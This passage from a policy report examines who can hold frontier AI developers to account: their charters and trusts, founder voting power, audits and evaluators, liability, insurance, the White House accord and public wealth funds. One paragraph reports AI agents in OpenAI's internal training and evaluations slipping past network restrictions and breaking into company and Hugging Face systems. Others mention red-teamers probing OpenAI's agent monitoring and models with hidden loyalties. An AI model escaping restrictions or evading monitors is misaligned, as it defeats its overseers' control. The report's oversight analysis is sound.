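- The chair of that committee can't be a director of the company.
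- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The second condition is stricter than the duty on Anthropic's directors, who must balance safety against profit. The third gives a named committee the power to stop releases, which Anthropic's trust lacks. Two attorneys general can also enforce OpenAI's promises in court. In Bovens's terms, they are a forum that can impose consequences, and voters can replace them if they fail to do so.

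Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. They are supposed to judge decisions they helped make, on behalf of a foundation whose wealth depends on the company's share price. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals but that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two of the foundation's directors are more independent. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

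Under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or a person he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee therefore has to learn of a problem and step in, instead of approving each release. Its power is much weaker if it receives information late.

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated tens of millions of dollars to it, sued over its turn towards profit. He argued that Altman and others had broken a promise to keep it a charity. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. The verdict left the restructuring in place but did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promises to its donors.

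The settlement could still change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it because the company's structure made a stock market listing difficult. The same article describes a paper that presents Anthropic as the better model, but not as having resolved the tension between mission and investors.

### Founders without a mission body

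At other large AI companies, founders hold most of the votes and no separate body protects a public purpose. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta, though he owns only roughly an eighth of its stock. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. Musk has a large majority of the votes at SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026.

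| Company | Who can choose most directors | Could one person replace them? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | no |
| OpenAI | the OpenAI Foundation | no |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin together | no |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | yes |
| SpaceX | Musk | yes |

The last column matters for power concentration because if Zuckerberg or Musk wanted a model with a hidden loyalty, directors who objected could lose their seats, although employees, regulators and courts might still resist. At Anthropic, four founders acting together could replace at most three directors. Zuckerberg's and Musk's votes also let them slow down without fearing a shareholder revolt. Shareholders can't tell in advance whether a founder will use that freedom carefully or recklessly.

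Google's AI laboratory DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, so that a single corporation would not control very powerful AI. The change needed approval from Google, its parent company, which ended the talks in 2021.

### Does the structure change conduct?

A charter's effect is hard to isolate because nobody can run the same company under two charters and compare the results. Anthropic's founders, for example, chose an unusual structure partly because they already worried about AI, so any care the company takes may come from them rather than from its trust. Decisions in which profit or competition conflicted with a company's public purpose provide more useful evidence.

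Anthropic faced such a decision over its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it set itself for handling dangerous abilities. From 2023 these committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would set the pace. The policy allowed the board to approve changes after consulting the trust. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority only in April, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The episode is therefore little evidence of how a board with a trust majority would behave, but it shows that Anthropic's public purpose is broad enough to support opposite policies.

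On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It had over 1,000 signatories within a week, and they included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the February change. Some signatories want faster AI development, so the signatures don't reflect a shared standard of safety.

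Anthropic had already responded in its registration statement to the charge that it was racing. In Mowshowitz's summary, the company will host outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but it thinks slowing down works only if the whole industry does so. It also expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. Its critics think this reasoning would excuse almost any race. On both accounts, the charter has not stopped Anthropic from racing. The trust and the Class F share protect it from shareholders who want faster growth, but they don't slow OpenAI or Google.

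Contracts also limit the directors. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, and would owe it even if the board paused development. The money from the share sales could cover payments at that rate for more than a year and a half. Anthropic could therefore afford to pause for a while, but each new commitment makes a pause more expensive.

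Research on older companies is more encouraging. Charitable foundations control several large Danish firms, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that such firms borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than firms with other owners. These are signs of patience, which would help a developer that needed to delay a product. But they don't show that a foundation would give up a profitable product to protect the public, and founders who create foundations may already have built unusually stable businesses.

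*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that foundation-owned companies performed better economically when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers and directors. The likely reason is that people judge a company more objectively when they don't run it. That reason applies to safety too, although the study didn't measure it, so OpenAI's overlapping boards are a cause for concern.

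Foundations sometimes use their power. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has about 28 per cent of the drug company's capital but 77 per cent of its votes, forced out the chair and most of the independent directors. Its motive was commercial, as it wanted the company to respond faster to falling sales. The intervention worked because the foundation had replacements ready and the company's scientists didn't threaten to leave.

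A mission board has less power if it doesn't control operations. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2022 Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business over the board's objections. The board could sue, but Unilever owned the assets and had already signed the sale.

Denmark also has a public authority that oversees foundations that control businesses and can remove board members who neglect their duties. Delaware has no equivalent agency for purpose trusts, so if Anthropic's trustees left board seats empty or appointed compliant directors, no official would be responsible for correcting them.

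## Audits, liability and the power to stop a release

No official supervises the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors, so the public depends on whoever can hold the company itself to account. For a frontier developer, accountability in Bovens's sense covers five separate powers: to inspect its models and records, demand reasons for a decision, halt a release or training run, punish, and replace the people in charge.

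US bank supervisors can enter a bank, make its managers explain themselves, order it to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its officers. They don't always act in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. Nobody has the same set of powers over an AI company, and in the United States several of the powers that do exist depend on companies keeping their promises.

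### Who could stop a release in December 2026

Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June, federal officials can vet the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers can decline to take part, Newsday reported. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump delayed signing it after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The government has also kept its voluntary testing framework private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories are unhappy about this, which is understandable if larger rivals know more about what the testers want.

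Anthropic's executives then decide whether to release the model, subject to the board. California requires the company to publish a report on the model and to tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

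| Power | Who holds it over Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | outside evaluators, federal testers | the company's consent |
| | European Commission | AI Act |
| Demand reasons | California, European Commission | statute |
| Halt | Anthropic's executives and board | company law |
| | European Commission, within the EU | AI Act |
| Punish | California, up to $1 million per violation | statute |
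| | European Commission, up to 3% of worldwide revenue | AI Act |
| | courts, through damages | liability law |
| Replace decision-makers | the trust, the founders and other shareholders | charter |

Leaving aside emergency powers, no US agency can block an AI model's release on safety grounds. If Anthropic's yearly revenue is $33 billion, about twice its revenue for the first half of 2026, its maximum European fine is about $1 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. At OpenAI, the foundation's safety committee can also halt a release.

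Even a perfect check at release would miss some dangers that arise during training and testing. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Stopping the break-ins would have required someone with the power to halt training and testing, and enough information to know when to use it.

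### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft, which also develops its own models, was not among them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

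1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensure that models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on them.

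Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and Amodei called it only "a start". The accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. A company that lied to customers or investors about complying could still face a case under ordinary laws against deception, but one that openly abandoned the accord would probably face only embarrassment.

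The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet all of its deadlines before its auditor had found anything.

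The accord also leaves open who may serve as an auditor, what counts as independence and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could satisfy the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A developer might hire a firm that helped design the controls being audited, or limit the audit to areas where it expects to do well. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these questions unanswered.

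The board committee has a similar weakness. Its members are supposed to be independent, but at both Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, a single person at each company has enough votes to replace them. The accord strengthens inspection but gives no one new authority over the person who controls the company.

### The Senate's attempts at a binding law

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would have made review of frontier models mandatory. A single senator can block such a request, and Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate therefore did not vote on the bill that day.

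Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating a different bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Earlier in September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By the end of the month, the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, as Everett and Gold (2026) first reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Meanwhile, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends in early January.

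A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company, in certain emergencies, to shut down a model already in use, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could work if the model runs only in a few data centres, but not if thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

Letting any one of several bodies stop a release would catch more dangerous models but also hold up more safe ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, in which a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. Suppose five bodies review each model independently, and each recognises a dangerous model half the time. Together they would stop 97 per cent of dangerous models, compared with 50 per cent for one body. If each also wrongly refuses one safe model in twenty, however, they would hold up 23 per cent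 of safe ones. These mistaken refusals do less harm if they are temporary, especially if the body has to publish its reasons and a court can review them. Those limits also make it harder for a president to use safety reviews to punish a disfavoured company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but they usually tested a particular model for particular abilities. In September 2026, Amodei promised evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

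In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

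These terms matter because the withheld material may change the conclusion. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

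Inspectors can also improve a company's conduct without any power to punish it. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for ways around the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they began, but it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI had good reason to cooperate after the summer's break-ins, and evaluators may have less influence when a fix would delay a valuable product.

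Mehta proposes comparing these arrangements by weighting each hour of testing by the tester's independence and access. An hour with full access to a model's weights and internal workings would count as 1, an hour with permission to fine-tune it as 0.7, and an hour with ordinary customer access as 0.2. Mehta calls these values placeholders, but weighting the hours would at least stop a company from presenting many hours of shallow testing as a thorough inspection, which a simple count would allow.

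### Who chooses the inspector

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies have provided access and tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR reported that donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. Because the companies don't pay METR, it lacks the usual temptation to please a client. But it still depends on them for access, and a company that dislikes its findings could offer less next time. Companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which non-public information it could disclose, the report explains. METR once stressed, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to be auditing anyone or providing meaningful accountability.

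| | Who pays | Who can end the inspection | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | donors | Anthropic | METR's report, with narrow redactions |
| Auditor under the accord | probably the developer | the developer | not specified |
| Financial auditor | the audited company | the company | a short formal opinion |
| US bank examiner | banks, through compulsory fees | not the bank | little, since most findings are confidential |

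Bank examiners show that inspectors can be funded by an industry and remain fairly independent if the industry cannot withhold the money. METR can tell the public more than bank examiners can, but it lacks their legal right to keep inspecting a company after reporting problems.

Financial auditing is a closer match for the accord, and its history is discouraging. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors of listed companies and barred those auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients. No comparable body yet checks the work of AI evaluators.

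One experiment suggests that audits can become more accurate when firms no longer choose and pay their own auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The changes were made together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Rechecking smoke from a chimney is also easier than rechecking a judgement about a model's hidden goals. Still, AI companies could pay for audits through a common fund, with someone else assigning the auditors, and this would need little new technology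 or science.

### Negligence and strict liability

Courts can make a company pay for harm even if no regulator inspected it. Under *negligence*, the person harmed must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a $2 million test would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves $10 million on average, so skipping it is negligent under Hand's test.

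The injured person has to prove what the company should have done, and the best evidence is usually on the company's own computers. Courts also have little settled practice to use as a standard. Audits and published safety frameworks could help, because a company that ignored its own auditor's warning would have trouble claiming that it took reasonable care.

Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Under this rule, courts don't have to decide how much care was reasonable, and a company has a reason to consider whether to release a model at all, since even a careful release might prove expensive. The injured person still has to prove that the company caused the harm, which is difficult when many people contributed to it, a problem Bovens calls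 "many hands".

An EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people can claim compensation for injury or property damage from a defective system without proving negligence. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Claimants must still generally show that the product was defective, and businesses cannot use the directive to claim for their own losses.

### When the harm exceeds what the company is worth

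A company cannot pay more than it has, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, analyses the consequences. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $500 million precaution would cut this to 0.2 per cent. The precaution would prevent $800 million of harm on average, so it is worth buying.

If the developer is worth only $20 billion, it would lose all of that in a disaster, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $80 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the company only 0.8 per cent of $20 billion, or $160 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $500 million. The company would have to be worth at least $62.5 billion for the precaution to pay for itself.

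A negligence rule works slightly better in this example because a company that buys the precaution has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, which removes its whole 1 per cent risk of ruin.

| Value of the company | What the precaution saves it under strict liability | What it saves under negligence | Does the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $160m | $200m | no |
| $55bn | $440m | $550m | only under negligence |
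| $100bn | $800m | $1,000m | yes |

The advantage depends on courts reliably telling careful companies from careless ones, which is doubtful for a technology this new.

Anthropic might be unable to pay for a $100 billion disaster, even though it is valued at about $1.5 trillion. Much of that value consists of expected profits, which could disappear after the disaster, and lenders with claims on particular assets would be paid before the victims. If the harm were $10 trillion, even the full value would cover only 15 per cent of it.

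*Limited liability* means that shareholders can lose what they invested, but creditors and victims normally cannot take their houses or savings. Someone who owns 1 per cent of the $20 billion company would lose $200 million, whereas 1 per cent of the harm is $1 billion. The rule also protects a parent company, which could put its riskiest work in a thinly funded subsidiary. The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should pay, in proportion to their holdings, for the harm their company does. That would give investors a strong reason to care about safety, but it would also deter ordinary savers and might shift shares to owners whom courts could not reach.

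None of these rules would deter a founder or president from using AI to seize power, because someone who expects to control the courts has no reason to fear a lawsuit. Only powers that can be used before such an attempt would help prevent it.

### Compulsory insurance

Legislators could require a developer to insure itself before releasing a model, much as drivers must insure their cars. If the $20 billion company had to buy $50 billion of cover, an insurer that priced the policy at exactly its expected cost would charge a careless developer $500 million and a careful one $100 million. The precaution would then save the company $400 million in premiums and $160 million of its own expected losses, and this total saving of $560 million would make it worth buying.

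This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. Insurers would therefore need inspectors, and unlike an auditor hired to satisfy the accord, an insurer loses money if its inspector is too lenient. But insurers have almost no record of AI disasters on which to base prices. They also rely on customers not all suffering losses at once, and a flaw shared by several models could cause many losses together.

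The American nuclear industry has a partial solution. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the reactor operators contribute to a pool that brings the total to about $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a reason to care whether the others are careful. The law caps the industry's liability at that $16 billion total, so the public bears the largest losses. AI companies might lobby for a similar cap in return for accepting compulsory insurance.

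### Whether liability favours large companies

Damages rise with the harm a company causes, so they need not burden small firms more than large ones, but the fixed costs of legal defense and insurance do. A company needs lawyers even for cases it wins, and an insurer may charge a high minimum premium because inspecting a small developer takes almost as much work as inspecting a large one. As in the entry model, these costs matter little at the frontier but can drive companies out of smaller markets. Cautious customers may also favor larger developers, which are better able to promise to cover customers' legal claims.

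But weak liability favours small companies in a way that is hard to defend. The $20 billion developer in the example leaves $80 billion of a possible loss to other people. At a 1 per cent risk, this is in effect an $800 million subsidy for doing something dangerous without being able to pay for the damage. Making the developer bear that cost might drive it out of business, but in this case losing a competitor would be acceptable.

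The required insurance should therefore depend on how much harm a model could do, with no large minimum for every company that uses AI. A start-up whose software schedules dental appointments would need little cover, but one whose model could help someone make a biological weapon would need as much as Google would for the same model.

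## Government shareholding and public wealth funds

A government can become a shareholder in an AI company as one way to give part of the gains to people who lose their jobs because a model works well. Damages do not help these people, because they compensate only those whom a model has harmed. A government may also want shares so that it can influence what the company does. A stake that achieves one of these aims may be useless for the other.

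### Money, votes and vetoes

A *passive stake* gives the state economic ownership but no say in decisions. The US government's holding in the chipmaker Intel comes close to this. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion in promised federal funding into about 10 per cent of Intel's stock. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. By July 2026 the shares were worth five times what the government paid, according to Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. That is a paper gain of roughly $105 per American. Intel stopped paying dividends in 2024, so the government would have to sell shares to get cash. The government also has influence over Intel that doesn't come from votes. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive resign.

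A *voting stake* lets a government act like any other large shareholder. The German state of Lower Saxony owns about 12 per cent of the carmaker Volkswagen but has 20 per cent of the votes. Major decisions at Volkswagen need more than 80 per cent approval, so Lower Saxony can block them.

A *golden share* is a special share that gives its holder, often a government, a veto over named decisions. The Trump administration demanded one in 2025 before it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. The share pays nothing, but the company needs the government's consent to move its headquarters or jobs abroad, cut promised investment or close certain plants. US Steel's charter gives these powers to Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the commerce secretary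 warned that Trump would use the share, the *Wall Street Journal* reported.

China's *special management shares* give the state a seat on a company's board with only a tiny stake. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, paid about $300,000 for 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary. The stake lets it appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance owns TikTok and is a leading Chinese AI developer. It is hard to tell how much the share adds to the Communist Party's power, because the party can already put pressure on the company through licences, censorship rules and the courts.

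### What Sanders's bill would do

US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would put half the stock of every large AI company into a *sovereign wealth fund*, a state-owned investment fund held for the public. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Both Nvidia and OpenAI would therefore have to give up shares. A company with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and the fund would receive half of the AI business only.

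Companies would pay by issuing new shares. In an example from American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company.

The tax would also apply to later share issues, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Whenever a company sold stock or awarded it to employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number of shares for free. Suppose a company worth $200 billion sells $10 billion of new stock, making it worth $210 billion. The fund's half grows from $100 billion to $105 billion. The new investors hold the $10 billion they paid for, which leaves the earlier private owners with $95 billion, down from $100 billion. The fund's stake therefore grows by half of any money raised from investors, which would have been about $58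 billion on the $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its share sales in November.

This favours companies that can pay for training from their own revenue. The fund owns half of that revenue, so it bears half the cost of a new model and receives half the profit. A newcomer's investors would pay the full cost but receive only half the profit. In the entry model with a $400 billion market and a $10 billion fixed cost, five firms could each recover their costs, but only three could if investors keep half of each firm's earnings.

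Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would choose nominees for four seats from a list supplied by the Senate majority leader and for the other three from a list supplied by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms and could not own shares in the companies or work for them for five years afterwards. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

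The commission would cast all the fund's votes and use them to elect as many directors as it could. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not profit. The fund's directors could put these goals ahead of the company's financial interests, and other shareholders could not sue over it. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

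### Getting past a founder's special share

A public wealth fund can own half of a company's stock and hold less than half of its votes. If a fund received half of Anthropic's ordinary shares, the founders would keep the 50.1 per cent of the general vote that comes with their Class F share. The fund would have half of the remaining 49.9 per cent, or about 25 per cent of the votes, so the founders could always outvote it.

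The bill seems to account for this. It would require companies to issue shares to the fund in proportion to "class of interest", regardless of charter provisions on issuing stock. On a plain reading, Anthropic would have to create a second Class F share. Its registration statement fixes the total votes of Class F, so the two shares would carry 25.05 per cent each.

| | Votes now | Fund gets half the ordinary shares | Fund gets half of every class |
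|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' special share | 50.1% | 50.1% | 25.05% |
| Private owners of ordinary shares | 49.9% | 24.95% | 24.95% |
| Public fund | none | 24.95% | 50% |

The founders' ordinary shares fall in the second row. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any resolution that needed a majority. It would also win most contested elections for directors, because some private shareholders never vote. The same rule would affect Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the directors through a special share. The commission would get an identical share and could block the trust's choices. If Meta's separated AI business kept the parent's share classes, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from 61 per cent to about 30.

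A company might still get around the rule through a charter term that removes a share's votes when anyone but a founder holds it. The bill overrides charter terms that would stop the shares from being issued, but it does not clearly override this kind. Companies would have 90 days after the bill became law to try adding such terms, unless Congress closed the gap first.

### Checking the promise of $1,000 a person

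Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that the fund could pay more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of about 340 million people. But the result depends heavily on the value of the shares. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* valued a half stake in the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion, before OpenAI and Anthropic had sold shares to the public.

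| What the fund holds | Value | 5% payout | Per person each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all covered companies, by Sanders's estimate | $7tn | $350bn | $1,029 |
| Half of the top seven, by the *Examiner*'s estimate | $2.5tn | $125bn | $368 |
| 5% of all covered companies | $700bn | $35bn | $103 |
| 5% of OpenAI, if it is worth $1tn | $50bn | $2.5bn | $7 |

The bigger problem is finding the cash. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that Sanders told reporters the money would come from dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend on their half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to collect $350 billion. The companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. At a value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's part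 would be $75 billion a year, more than four times its revenue for the first half of 2026.

Selling shares is the obvious alternative. The bill says that no payout may require a sale, but it does not forbid the commission from choosing to sell, although Roll Call reported that the fund could not. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose research the bill draws on, expect regular sales. They think the stake is large enough for the fund to sell shares without losing influence. That would be true for a few years, but if the fund sold 5 per cent of its remaining shares every year, its half of each company would shrink to 30 per cent after ten years and to less than a quarter after fourteen. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, similarly argues that a government which keeps selling may eventually have no revenue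 left.

The bill also does not guarantee the 5 per cent. It only authorises the spending, so Congress would have to approve the money every year and could put it towards health care, education or housing instead of cheques.

### What Alaska and Norway do differently

When legislators decide how much a public fund pays residents, the payments can vary widely, as they have in Alaska. The state has put part of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s, and the fund now has more than $89 billion. Like Sanders's fund, it makes about 5 per cent of its value available each year. That would be around $6,000 per resident, but in 2025 legislators spent most of the money on state services and paid each resident $1,000, down from $3,284 in 2022. Alaskans benefited from those services, but people who rely on a dividend to replace lost wages need a steadier one.

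Norway's fund, worth roughly $2 trillion, pays no dividends to individuals. The government may spend about 3 per cent of it a year through the national budget. The central bank manages the fund and invests it only abroad, across thousands of companies. The bank may not hold more than 10 per cent of the votes in any of them.

| | Norway | Alaska | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | oil and gas revenue | oil royalties | new shares from AI companies |
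| Investments | worldwide, outside Norway | worldwide | AI companies |
| Typical stake in a company | small, at most 10% of votes | small | half |
| Yearly payout | about 3%, to the budget | about 5%, to the budget and residents | 5%, if Congress approves |

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that both governments saved revenue from resources they already owned or controlled. The bill's answer is that AI is a public resource too, because developers trained their models on the work of millions of people.

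Norway spreads its money across industries so that trouble in one can't ruin the fund, whereas Sanders's fund would depend on a single industry. His office argues that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. Taxpayers would have put in no money, but the fund would own half of any value lost, and its payments would fall as a result. There is still a good argument for holding AI shares in particular. If AI replaces much human work, wages would fall just as AI companies became more valuable, so the fund would pay most when people most needed it. If AI disappointed investors, the fund would pay little, but more people would still have their jobs.

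### What the companies and the president have proposed

Trump also likes the idea of the public owning shares in AI companies. On 5 June 2026 he told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and said, "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). In February 2025 he had issued an executive order calling for a national sovereign wealth fund. No such fund exists, and DeHaven points out that only Congress could create one.

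In early July the *Financial Times* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reports that Altman suggested the other leading AI companies do the same. The talks had gone on for more than a year and covered a donation of 1 to 5 per cent, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 per cent, the fund could pay each American about $100 a year. No such transfer appears to have been agreed by early December.

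As of July, Anthropic had not discussed a government stake in the company with the White House, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). The company has nonetheless suggested national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also mentioned taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax to pay for income support.

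Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund started with 5 per cent of the company, and the board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). If each rise is measured from the previous threshold, tenfold growth would allow five additions and bring the total to 15 per cent. The fund might give to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose their jobs. But Anthropic owns it outright, so the public has no right to the money and no way to challenge how the company spends it.

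Bearer-Friend and Polcz distrust voluntary offers because they expect privately negotiated, non-voting shares that a later administration could give back. They also suspect that companies would get weaker regulation in return. There is no public evidence of such a trade, but companies have reason to want the president's goodwill. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and later lifted them. A company that has just faced such controls may not feel free to refuse when the government asks for shares.

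### A regulator with a share of the profits

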